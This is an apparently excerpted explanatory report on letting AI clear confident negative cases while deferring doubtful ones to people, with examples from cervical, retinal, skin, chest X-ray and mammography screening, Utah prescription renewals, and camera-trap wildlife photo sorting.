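In cervical screening, a trained screener searches a slide of cells under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Most slides are normal. About 6.7% of the women screened in England in 2008–09 had an abnormal result (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011, *MAVARIC*). The work is tiring enough that guidelines limit screeners to five hours a day at the microscope.

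The American company NeoPath first sold its AutoPap machine as a check on slides that people had already read. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it to examine slides first, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. The machine then reported up to 25% of slides as normal and laboratory staff screened the rest, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. In a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, this produced fewer false negatives and false positives than the usual practice.

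The machine later became the BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler. It scans each slide and ranks it by the likelihood of abnormal cells. It labels the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, "no further review", and a laboratory can report them as negative and file them. Slides with a technical problem go to staff whatever their rank. For the remaining slides, a motorised microscope shows the screener ten places the software has picked. If she sees abnormal cells in any of them, she searches the whole slide.

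FocalPoint therefore combines deferral with AI assistance, and the MAVARIC trial tested both. The trial included 72,837 women in Greater Manchester, nearly all screened between 2006 and 2009 in the ordinary NHS programme. Staff read the slides of 24,566 women by hand only. They read the slides of the other 48,271 twice, once by hand and once with one of two automated systems, and the worse result decided each woman's care. A person also read the slides that FocalPoint would have cleared, so the researchers could count the cases of disease that clearing them would have missed.

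FocalPoint marked 22% of slides as needing no further review. Those slides came from 3.1% of the women found to have CIN2+ (cancer, or precancerous changes serious enough to treat). Skipping a random 22% of slides would have missed about 22% of these cases. The trial had added some slides from clinics that investigate women with abnormal results, where disease is much more common. Among routine screening slides alone, skipping the slides FocalPoint marked would have missed less than 1% of cases. As in Córdoba, these figures leave out any disease that the human reader also missed.

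Guided reading did worse, finding 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than reading by hand (relative difference, 95% confidence interval 5% to 15%). In most of the missed cases, the software had taken the screener to the abnormal cells and she had not recognised them. This is the reverse of the Córdoba result, where clearing missed cancers and AI-supported reading found extra ones.

Screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day with guided reading, but they found it more monotonous, and the cost per case detected was almost the same as by hand. Clearing slides saved money, even after the cost of the equipment. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that reading every slide by hand would be better value only if the NHS was willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+. They advised against guided reading but thought "no further review" was worth considering further, perhaps with a quick human look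 at the cleared slides. Screeners already gave slides reported as negative a second look of about 90 seconds.

The NHS adopted the suggestion within months. LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011), which relays an announcement by the supplier, reports that the screening programme approved "no further review" based on MAVARIC.

The practice has since ended in England, mostly because laboratories changed their tests and slides rather than because of missed disease. *Reviewing historic SurePath slides* reports that by December 2019 every English laboratory had switched to testing samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer. They had also all moved to ThinPrep slides, but FocalPoint was approved for SurePath slides and old-fashioned smears. Public Health England's *Cervical screening*, the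 official guidance on "no further review", has been withdrawn because the programme no longer uses the equipment.

The HPV test also now gives most of the all-clears, so laboratories mainly examine cells from women who test positive. IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a model of the English workload with 479,125 slides a year. In 2008–09 the programme screened 3.6 million women. The remaining slides come from women at higher risk, so a machine that can only clear the safest slides is less useful.

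Under current proposals, a person reviews every slide. IBMS wants AI-assisted reading to be "human-led", with staff responsible for each result. The model it cites predicts that one such product, Hologic's Genius, would cut staff time per slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. That would save far more time than clearing a fifth of slides could. But the model assumes that assisted readers are as accurate as unassisted ones, and MAVARIC found that with earlier products they were not. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening policy, has not recommended AI-assisted cytology for routine use. Scotland has approved it in principle, provided that tests there show it is no less accurate than current practice.

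### Retinal photographs in Scotland

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This is called diabetic retinopathy, and it can lead to blindness. Early treatment protects sight, so screening services regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. In Scotland, software called iGradingM checks the photographs first. It separates visits whose photographs are good enough to grade and show no retinopathy from visits whose photographs a person must grade, according to *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024).

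The software therefore sends blurred photographs to a person, as it does photographs of diseased eyes, because it cannot classify either as free of disease. This builds in the check on image quality that the Córdoba researchers want programmes to set up before they leave mammograms unread by a person.

WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* reports that iGradingM clears about 40% of patients, whom the service invites back in one or two years. Human graders look at everyone else's photographs. This is routine care across the whole country. iGradingM uses a support vector machine, a method that predates the deep neural networks behind most current medical AI.

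Before the national service adopted the software, researchers in the Grampian region compared it with manual grading, judging both against a separate reference grading. The software detected 90.5% of patients with any retinopathy, compared with 86.5% for manual grading. Among 330 patients with more than mild disease, the software missed seven and manual grading missed three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 46% of cases needed no manual grading. The researchers estimated a saving of £200,000 a year for Scotland's 160,000 people with diabetes, or £1.25 each.

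A deep-learning grader may replace iGradingM. The 2024 study developed one from the images and grades of 179,944 Scottish patients and compared it with iGradingM.

The other UK programmes still rely on human graders, although researchers have tested software on their records. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The study had invited the makers of 25 systems, so the eight tested may perform better than the market as a whole. It found that the systems had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk retinopathy and performed similarly across population groups. It concluded that such systems could safely select which patients' photographs need a human grader. In July 2025, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening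 Programme*, by Geppert, Kumar and colleagues, set out a plan for reviewing the evidence on automated grading.

Retinal photographs were also an early test of deferral by uncertainty. Christian Leibig, who later led the German mammography simulation, and his colleagues published *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* in 2017. They ran a network many times on each photograph, switching off a different random part each time, and took disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. Handing over the photographs with the most disagreement, no more than a fifth of the total, was enough to raise the network above the 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity that the NHS recommended.

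In that scheme, Leibig's network would have classified some eyes as healthy and others as diseased, and referred the uncertain cases to a person. The Scottish software, iGradingM, never diagnoses retinopathy. A person grades the obviously diseased eyes as well as the doubtful ones, which takes some extra time but means that no one starts treatment based on the software's output alone.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

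A skin program called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) assesses higher-risk patients, whose family doctors have already examined a mole or other lesion and urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. If DERM classifies the lesion as harmless, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's assessment. Suspicious lesions go to a specialist.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally accepted this use of DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Hospitals may use DERM for three years while researchers gather evidence to confirm that it works and is worth its cost, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. DERM has a Class III European certificate, the class for the highest-risk medical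 devices. In March 2026 NICE updated its plan for gathering the evidence but left the recommendation in place.

One of NICE's safeguards applies however confident the AI is. In its *Resource impact summary report* (2025), NICE asks for a health professional to review every patient with black or brown skin, to reduce the risk of missed or delayed diagnoses. The model's score may be unreliable for patients who differ from most of those in its training data. Having a person review all these patients avoids relying on that score, but means they don't benefit from any time the software saves.

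The same document makes DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, responsible for monitoring the software's accuracy. Hospitals need not do so unless they agree to. This spares them work, but it means the company monitors its own product's errors, and the errors that matter most are hard to find. If software wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she will be invited for another in two or three years, but a patient discharged with a missed melanoma has no next appointment. That mistake is found only if the patient notices a change and goes back to the doctor.

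According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England's guidance of December 2025 nevertheless recommends that hospitals already using DERM move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Until they do, a specialist still checks the lesions that DERM classifies as harmless, which amounts to AI assistance. Hospitals could also use that period to collect the missing evidence, by counting how often their specialists overrule DERM.

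### Normal chest X-rays in Denmark

Chest X-rays are among the most common imaging tests, and a radiologist normally writes a report on each one. ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, can write the report itself if it classifies the X-ray as normal, and it leaves all others to the radiologist.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested ChestLink on past X-rays. According to HealthDay's *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2023), the researchers collected consecutive X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020, and three chest radiologists labelled each one as critical, otherwise remarkable, unremarkable or normal. ChestLink could have reported 7.8% of the 1,529 patients' X-rays on its own, or roughly 120. Plesner told AuntMinnie that the team "could not find a single chest x-ray" on which the software had made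 a major mistake. But even if it made major mistakes on 1% of the X-rays it cleared, it could easily have made none in a sample of about 120.

The share cleared is small compared with the 63.6% of mammograms in Córdoba, partly because few of the patients had normal chests. AuntMinnie reports that the software could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays. Since those made up 7.8% of the total, only about 28% of all the X-rays were normal. Even software that cleared every normal X-ray and no others would have left the radiologists with nearly three-quarters of the total. Among outpatients, who are generally healthier than people in hospital beds, the share that ChestLink could report rose to 11.6%, according to RSNA.

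A follow-up by the same group judged AI against radiologists' own error rate, using X-rays from 1,961 patients with a median age of 72, again from four Danish hospitals. According to RSNA, the aim was to find how many unremarkable X-rays, a broader category than normal ones, AI could clear without increasing diagnostic errors. This is more practical than asking whether the software misses anything, because radiologists also miss findings.

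How serious the misses are matters as well as how many there are. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that the software made fewer critical misses than radiologists at many settings. At a sensitivity of 95.4%, its rate of critical misses was just over 1%. A hospital could clear more X-rays by lowering the sensitivity, but it would have to decide how many critical misses to accept.

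Both studies used old records, so neither left a patient without a radiologist's report. In RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the first team suggested following up with a larger study of current patients in which radiologists still review the AI's reports. After a separate comparison in which radiologists outperformed several AI tools at identifying lung diseases, Plesner said in RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* that AI was effective at recognising normal X-rays but should not make diagnoses on its own.

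### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah extended the same division of work beyond images. Under an agreement with the state, an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the scheme covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system automatically passes doubtful requests to a physician. Supporters hope it will help patients who struggle to get renewals because doctors are scarce or appointments are expensive.

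State officials have described the task in two different ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents renewals as "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says the AI will take part in medical decision-making. The second description is closer to the law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

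The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the state's own medical regulator, objected in a letter to the policy office on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state replied the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter.

The first results give the board some support. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the physicians were right whenever they disagreed, the AI's selective risk was 9%, or six to seven wrong renewals per 100 requests. Some of the disagreements may have been matters of judgement, but the reviewers were Doctronic's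 own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review.

During this phase, physicians checked the AI's decisions before they took effect, so its true coverage was zero. The 72% recommendation rate shows only how much work the AI would take over if the checks stopped. The 9% disagreement rate is a reason to find out which renewals the physicians rejected, and to adjust the rules for deferring cases, before the checks stop.

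Meanwhile, the state is expanding the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Legion, Nolla and August AI now run pilots too, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

### What makes a check suitable

In each of these settings, the only answer the software may give on its own is the one that calls for no further action. The settings differ more in what happens after a wrong answer.

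| Check | Answer the software may give alone | Next chance to catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical slide (England, until 2019) | No further review | Next screening, in three or five years |
| Retinal photograph (Scotland) | Gradable, no retinopathy | Next screening, in one or two years |
| Skin lesion | Harmless | No fixed date; the patient must return |
| Chest X-ray | Normal | No fixed date; a doctor must order another test |
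| Repeat prescription (Utah, planned) | Renew | Next renewal, in 30 to 90 days |

Letting the software issue only all-clears makes its errors simpler to manage. If it wrongly flags a case as possible disease, a person spends a few minutes reviewing it. Only a wrong all-clear can harm a patient, so a service can set the threshold based on that error alone.

The scheme also needs plenty of normal cases, both to save work and to keep misses rare. Suppose software wrongly clears one diseased patient in 50. If 1% of 10,000 people have the disease, it misses two. If 20% have the disease, it misses 40, and there are fewer healthy people to clear. The scheme therefore suits screening better than hospital X-rays or urgent referrals. There can also be little reason to use the scheme if a cheap test, such as the HPV test, has already removed most healthy people.

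A scheduled next check limits the harm from a missed case if the disease progresses slowly enough. Retinopathy and precancerous changes in the cervix usually take years to become dangerous, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears will often still be treatable at her next screening. A melanoma or a lung tumour may progress too quickly for that, and patients cleared by DERM or ChestLink have no scheduled next check. Both systems therefore need a lower rate of missed disease than would be acceptable in a screening programme, even though their patients are more likely to be ill.

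## The case for letting AI sort the wildlife photographs it is sure of

Camera-trap surveys, like screening programmes, produce mostly images that need no action. Grass moving in the wind can trigger a camera when no animal is there. Palmer, Huebner and colleagues (2021) report in *Crowdsourcing, computing, and conservation* that about 80% of triggers record no animal in a typical survey by Snapshot Safari, the African network that grew out of Snapshot Serengeti. Ecologists have been readier than doctors to let software decide, because losing a wildlife photograph does not put a patient at risk. Software can discard the empty photographs and identify the animals in the rest, and some researchers accept its high-confidence identifications without checking them.

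The network's roughly 1,500 cameras take more than three million photographs a year. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Iterative human and automated identification of wildlife images* that one trained expert needs about 200 working days to label a million, so three million would keep nearly three experts busy all year. Snapshot Safari relies instead on volunteers at Zooniverse, a website where the public helps researchers classify data. Individual volunteers make mistakes, so the project originally showed each capture (the one to three photographs from a single trigger) to 10–25 people if it contained an animal and 5–10 if it was empty, then used the most common answer as the label. This made the labels accurate but multiplied the volunteers' work.

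Relying on volunteers also delayed the data, because new camera-trap projects joined Zooniverse faster than new volunteers did. Before Snapshot Safari added AI, one batch of Serengeti photographs took six months to collect and then 452 days to label. The oldest photographs were about 21 months old by the time the labelling was finished. Palmer and colleagues argue that the data lose value when they are delayed, because park managers use them to track populations and to judge whether a conservation programme is working.

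### From memory card to species name

Most current pipelines follow roughly the same steps.

1. A detector searches each photograph for animals, people and vehicles, and draws a box around each one it finds. Photographs without a box count as empty.
2. The program crops the photograph to the box, which removes most of the background.
3. A classifier gives the cropped image a score for each species it has learned.
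4. The program accepts the top-scoring species if its score is above a threshold.
5. Staff or volunteers label the remaining photographs, and ideally check a sample of the accepted ones.

A project can automate only part of the sorting and have people name every animal. In *A versatile, semi-automated image analysis workflow for time-lapse camera trap image classification*, Celis, Ungar and colleagues (2024) recommend this for their bait stations in Finnmark (Arctic Norway) and Yamal (Arctic Russia). Snowfall sets off motion sensors there, so the cameras take a photograph every five minutes instead. Animals appear in only 6.9% of the photographs from Finnmark and 2% of those from Yamal.

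The researchers used MegaDetector, a free detector, and accepted any box with a score of at least 0.1 out of 1. This low threshold protects sensitivity (here, the share of animal photographs found) but lets in many rocks and sticks. To help remove these false detections, MegaDetector's software groups boxes that keep appearing in the same spot, and a reviewer looks at one example from each group. About an hour and a half of this review cut the number of boxes from 99,509 to 36,886. The researchers then trained a second model to recognise the rocks and bait at their sites. In Finnmark, it reduced false alarms from 23,593 photographs to 6,242 but lost 132 that did show an animal. People therefore had about 130 fewer empty photographs to check for each animal photograph lost.

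In a season of photographs that the researchers had not used in training, people would have had to check 9.2% of the images from Finnmark and 3.9% from Yamal. The software missed 1.4% of the animal photographs from Finnmark and 15% from Yamal.

Whether 15% is too many depends on what the survey is for. Ecologists often count the days on which a camera recorded a species, and an animal that the software misses in one frame may appear in the next. When Celis and colleagues compared MegaDetector's results with manual labels in Yamal, its count of days was too low for 6 of 32 combinations of species and camera, mostly by one day. But the shortfalls were in magpies, mountain hares and willow ptarmigan, and the last two are white in winter. MegaDetector also found very few ptarmigan in the evenings, when human reviewers found more. Errors of this kind would spoil a study of when ptarmigan are active,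 even though they barely affect a count of the days on which foxes appear.

Setting all this up took about 160 hours. Celis and colleagues calculate that the time saved would equal the setup time after about 960,000 photographs, roughly two seasons' worth from both regions. A long-running survey can easily recover those hours, but a student with one summer's data might do better to label the photographs by hand.

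### Matching the volunteers

Identifying species without a person is harder than discarding empty photographs. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of both jobs software could take over without lowering accuracy. They trained neural networks on Snapshot Serengeti's 3.2 million photographs, using labels from the project's volunteers. One network separated empty photographs from the rest with 96.8% accuracy. The researchers then averaged the scores of nine networks to choose among 48 species. Judged against experts' labels, the nine networks together were right 94.9% of the time and the volunteers 96.6%.

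The researchers closed the gap by withholding every species label with a score below 43%. The software still labeled 97.2% of the animal photographs and was right on 96.6% of them. By subtraction, it would have been right on only about a third of the rest, so even a mediocre volunteer could do better on those.

The study's best-known result, which includes the empty photographs, is that software could label 99.3% of the collection as accurately as volunteers and save them more than 17,000 hours. Most of that 99.3% is empty photographs, which make up three-quarters of the collection, and the evidence for them is weaker. Norouzzadeh and colleagues set no threshold for identifying blanks and had no expert labels for that task, so they assumed that volunteers were 96.6% accurate at it too. If the network's errors fell evenly on empty and occupied photographs, it would discard about 3.2% of those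 that showed an animal, and nobody would look at them again.

The software also saves less work when researchers need to count the animals as well as identify them. Volunteers counted correctly 90% of the time and the software 63.1%. For the software to match the volunteers, the researchers had to raise its confidence threshold to 79%, and it then handled only 44.5% of the animal photographs. Researchers who need herd sizes would therefore still send most of their animal photographs to people.

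Few projects have millions of labelled photographs to learn from. Norouzzadeh and colleagues simulated smaller projects by taking a network already trained to recognise everyday objects and training it further on a limited number of Serengeti images. With 1,500 labelled photographs, which take one person about four hours to label, software could handle 41% of the work at the volunteers' accuracy. The share rose to 83% with 15,000 photographs and 91.4% with 50,000. The simulated projects were all samples of a single survey, so the experiment shows how many labels a new project might need but not how its own landscape and animals would affect the result.

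### Software and volunteers on Zooniverse

Those savings were calculated from old photographs. Zooniverse's *citizen science projects have a surprising new partner the computer* (2019) describes a test on a live South African project, Camera CATalogue. Marco Willi, then a master's student at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues began the test in late 2017. Volunteers saw the model's answer and could swipe on a phone to agree or disagree. If the first volunteer agreed with the model, the project showed the photograph to no one else. If not, a second volunteer gave an opinion. The project classified photographs of vehicles or bare vegetation 43% faster.

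In Willi's scheme, a person looked at every photograph, so the software decided nothing alone and coverage was zero. It saved labour by needing fewer people for each photograph. In Nalisnick and colleagues' terms, it was closer to combination than to delegation. It was also open to automation bias, because volunteers judged the model's answer without first giving their own.

The models were accurate enough to suggest letting them sort the photographs they were sure of. According to the University of Minnesota's *Citizen science projects have a surprising new partner*, they were right about empty photographs 91.2% to 98.0% of the time across four projects, and about species 88.7% to 92.7% of the time. When low-confidence predictions were left out, the models were as accurate as the volunteers.

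Snapshot Safari routinely uses similar rules, which Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024) describe in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*. If the software labels a capture empty and the first two volunteers agree, the project accepts the label. If either disagrees, three more people vote. If the software gives "wildebeest" a score of 80%, agreement from five volunteers is enough. For most other species, voting continues until at least half of ten volunteers, or a quarter of 15, choose the same animal.

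The average number of volunteers per Serengeti capture fell from 16.0 to 8.1, and the time to process a six-month batch fell from 452 days to 209. Palmer and colleagues report comparable accuracy with half the volunteers. The drop in days is weaker evidence, because the two batches come from different periods and the supply of volunteers varies widely. For example, the number of classifications per day more than doubled after one online seminar.

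The project could have saved more work by trusting the software's confident predictions. The software gave its answer to whether an animal was present a score above 95% for 74.4% of test captures, and 99.5% of those answers were right. If the software had decided these captures alone, it would have sorted 744,000 of every million and got about 3,700 wrong. Palmer and colleagues chose more cautious rules because an animal photograph that the software discards is lost data.

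Huebner and colleagues later checked which species were identified more accurately with volunteers' help. Experts labelled 5,314 Serengeti captures, including every available record of the rare species. The software alone got 34.89% wrong, while the software and volunteers together got 8.73% wrong. Rare species make up so much of the sample that both error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary photographs, so the results for individual species are more useful.

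| Species | Error rate, AI alone | Error rate, AI with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Wildebeest | 7.63% | 5.93% |
| Zebra | 5.63% | 1.25% |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.24% | 9.50% |
| Cheetah | 37.95% | 4.82% |
| Caracal | 82.76% | 3.45% |
| Aardwolf | 37.19% | 44.63% |

Volunteers corrected the labels for caracals, which the software usually mistook for lions because it had trained on only four photographs of them. They did little for wildebeest, one of the three most common species in the Serengeti photographs, and made the labels for Thomson's gazelles worse. Having ten people look at each gazelle is therefore a poor use of their time. Although the title of their paper calls human supervision "key", Huebner and colleagues accept that software may be accurate enough to label the most common species without it. Volunteers are not always enough for rare species, however. They so often labelled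 aardwolves "striped hyena" that showing the photographs to more volunteers would not have helped, so those photographs need an expert.

### Retraining on the photographs people label

When a volunteer identifies a caracal that the software could not, researchers can use the answer to train the software as well as to fill a gap in the data. Miao and colleagues built their system around this idea, using 630,544 photographs from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. Each time new photographs arrive, the software labels those it is confident about and people label the rest. The researchers then retrain the software on both sets of labels before the next batch.

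The loop is meant for surveys that run for years, during which species arrive and disappear. Because the usual confidence score is unreliable for newcomers, Miao and colleagues replaced it. An unfamiliar animal may produce weak raw outputs for every species, but the network's final layer rescales them to sum to one, which can turn the least weak into a high score. The replacement, called an energy score, combines the raw outputs before rescaling:

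E(x) = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the raw output for species i on photograph x, and T is a constant that the researchers choose. Strong outputs make E low, and the system defers a photograph when E is too high. On one set of test photographs, both scores gave about 80% coverage and about 91% accuracy. But the energy score flagged 90.1% of photographs from categories without a label, compared with 59.3% for the usual score.

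That comparison makes the energy score look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had tuned the network on other photographs from the same unlabelled categories. Two species that later returned to Gorongosa, African wild dogs through a reintroduction programme and leopards on their own, provided a more realistic test. The system passed 20 of 24 wild dog photographs and four of five leopard photographs to people. The numbers are small, but park staff would particularly want to see these photographs.

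In the main experiment, people labelled 21.3% of the second batch. Averaged over 41 categories, the retrained network was 77.2% accurate, compared with 75.8% for a network trained on human labels for the whole batch. The method therefore appeared to save nearly four-fifths of the labelling work without reducing accuracy.

The average counts the rare serval as heavily as the abundant baboon, however, so it hides a trade-off between accuracy on rare and common species. When Miao and colleagues trained their network with a method that favours rare species, accuracy on servals rose from 45% to 60%. But accuracy fell on each of the eight most-photographed animals, including baboons (from 87.3% to 81.1%) and bushbuck (from 84.5% to 72.3%). A team looking for rare animals might welcome this trade-off, but one monitoring antelope numbers probably would not.

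The researchers then ran the system on 623,333 new photographs from the same sites. It accepted its own label for 78.7% of them. Two experts checked a random 1,000 of the accepted labels and found 88.6% correct. At that rate, about 56,000 of the roughly 490,000 accepted labels were wrong. Miao and colleagues consider this accuracy high enough to relieve the bottleneck. But it is well below the 96.6% that Norouzzadeh and colleagues required, and the next version of the network learns from the errors. Miao and colleagues recommend repeating the random check with each batch. Checking a thousand photographs takes an expert about a fifth of a day by their estimate, so there is little reason to skip it.

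### A threshold for each species

Labels that pass the same confidence threshold are not equally reliable for every animal. At Gorongosa, such labels were right 91.3% of the time for waterbuck and 61.1% for banded mongooses. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) set a separate threshold for each species.

The researchers trained a network to identify 20 species of reef fish in underwater video from the island of Mayotte, in the Indian Ocean. It got 22% of new images wrong, often giving the wrong species a score above 90 out of 100. The researchers then ran it on a second set of videos with known answers and used the results to set a threshold score for each species. If an image's top score is below the threshold for that species, the program changes the label to "unsure" and leaves the fish for a person to identify.

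A single confidence threshold for all 20 species would have worked badly. For one damselfish, 95% of the correct identifications scored above 86.7, while for another, 95% scored above 99.99. A threshold of 99 would reject many correct identifications of the first fish and accept nearly all the doubtful identifications of the second.

Villon and colleagues set the thresholds in three ways, each for a different kind of survey.

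| Aim | Suggested use | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | – | 78.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Keep every correct answer, then cut errors | Spotting an invasive species early | 78.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Keep errors under 5% per species where possible | Analysing long videos | 75.5% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| Make as few errors as possible | Small surveys with many experts | 68.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

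These figures come from setting and testing the thresholds on the same images. When the researchers set the thresholds on separate videos, as a real survey would have to, the results changed by less than 2.6 percentage points, and the error rate at the strictest setting was 2.98%.

Placing each threshold just below the lowest-scoring correct answer achieves half of the improvement. It halves the errors, and people review only images the software would have got wrong. Moving from that setting to the strictest removes another 9.1 points of error but also sends people 9.8 points of images the software had identified correctly, or about one for each error removed.

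The method needs enough labelled images of every species to set its threshold. Villon and colleagues had at least 41 per species in the set they used for this. Many survey teams will not have that many pictures of the animals they care about most. The whole Gorongosa collection, for example, contained 22 photographs of pangolins.

### When "deer" is a good enough answer

When no species scores high enough, the software can sometimes name a broader group that does, instead of sending the photograph to a person. In a hypothetical example, it scores a blurred animal as 48% white-tailed deer, 41% mule deer and 6% elk. With a threshold of 80%, it cannot name the species. But all three belong to the deer family, and their scores add up to 95%, so it can record "deer".

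People also use a broader label when they can't identify the species in a photograph. The Gorongosa labels include "unknown antelope" and "unknown bird". Broader labels would also remove several of the mistakes that Huebner and colleagues found. Aardwolves and striped hyenas both belong to the hyena family, and a caracal that the software labels as a lion is still a cat. But the rule only works if the software is unsure, so a network that gives "lion" 97% for a caracal will not fall back to "cat".

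A broader label lets the AI label more photographs itself, but its value depends on whether the study needs a more specific one. "Deer" may be enough for a study of what wolves have to eat, but not for one of competition between two species of deer. Broader labels may be most useful where experts are scarcest. Reginato and Brandl (2026), in *Integrating deep learning, biological hierarchies, and high-resolution imagery*, are applying biological hierarchies to tiny bottom-dwelling reef fishes, a group of more than 3,000 species whose identification depends almost entirely on a few specialists. If a doubtful image would wait months for one of them, getting the correct family immediately may be more useful than waiting for the correct species.

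### What the current tools do

Ecologists no longer have to train their own network to sort photographs with AI. MegaDetector finds animals, people and vehicles but does not identify species. According to *camera trap ml survey*, a list of tools maintained by a MegaDetector contributor, people mainly use it to remove blank images from large surveys.

Google's SpeciesNet identifies animals using two models in sequence. According to Google's documentation, MegaDetector finds the animal and a classifier then identifies it. The classifier covers nearly 2,500 categories of mammals, birds and reptiles, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*, and gives a genus, family or broader group when it cannot identify the species. SpeciesNet has run since 2019 inside Wildlife Insights, an online platform where survey teams upload photographs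 and review the suggested labels. Google released it publicly in 2025, and Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, reported that more people than ever were using it. Snapshot Serengeti is one of its users. In July, Sharma and Zhao (2026) published a worked example for Australian researchers, *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, with photographs of feral pigs and wild cats in Queensland. AddaxAI, a free desktop program, runs MegaDetector and species classifiers for people who do not write code, and lets them choose a range of scores for which they will check the predictions by hand.

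The tools supply confidence scores, but each team has to decide which scores to trust and cannot simply copy another team's threshold. Norouzzadeh and colleagues could accept species labels with scores as low as 43%, while the strictest settings for reef fish required at least 99.86%. A team needs to set its threshold using its own labelled photographs, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, before it lets software label photographs unchecked.

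## The case for keeping a person on every case

Programmes can save labour without leaving any case entirely to software. European breast screening could do this because two radiologists normally read each mammogram. If AI did every second reading, radiologists would do half as many readings, and one would still look at every woman's images.

People who favour keeping a person on every case accept that AI helps. They argue that most of the benefit comes from skipping second readings and from pointing radiologists to cancers they would have overlooked, and that both are possible when a radiologist reads every exam. In the Córdoba trial, all the extra cancers were found in exams that radiologists had read with AI support. Having a person see every case also makes it clear who is responsible for the result, and that person may notice a problem the software was never trained to find.

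### One reader or two

The best evidence for this view is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southern Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, software scored each exam for risk, and at least one radiologist read every exam. One radiologist read the low-risk exams and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks on suspicious areas to help them.

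Readings fell by 44% in the MASAI trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A scheme that keeps one radiologist on every exam can save at most 50% of readings, so MASAI came close to the limit. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per exam, a 44% cut means nearly nine in ten exams had a single reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which the paired trial in Córdoba could not compare.

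| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than the rate with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion. This doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the evidence. The same caution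 applies to the invasive, large and aggressive cancers, for which Gommers and colleagues report the counts only descriptively.

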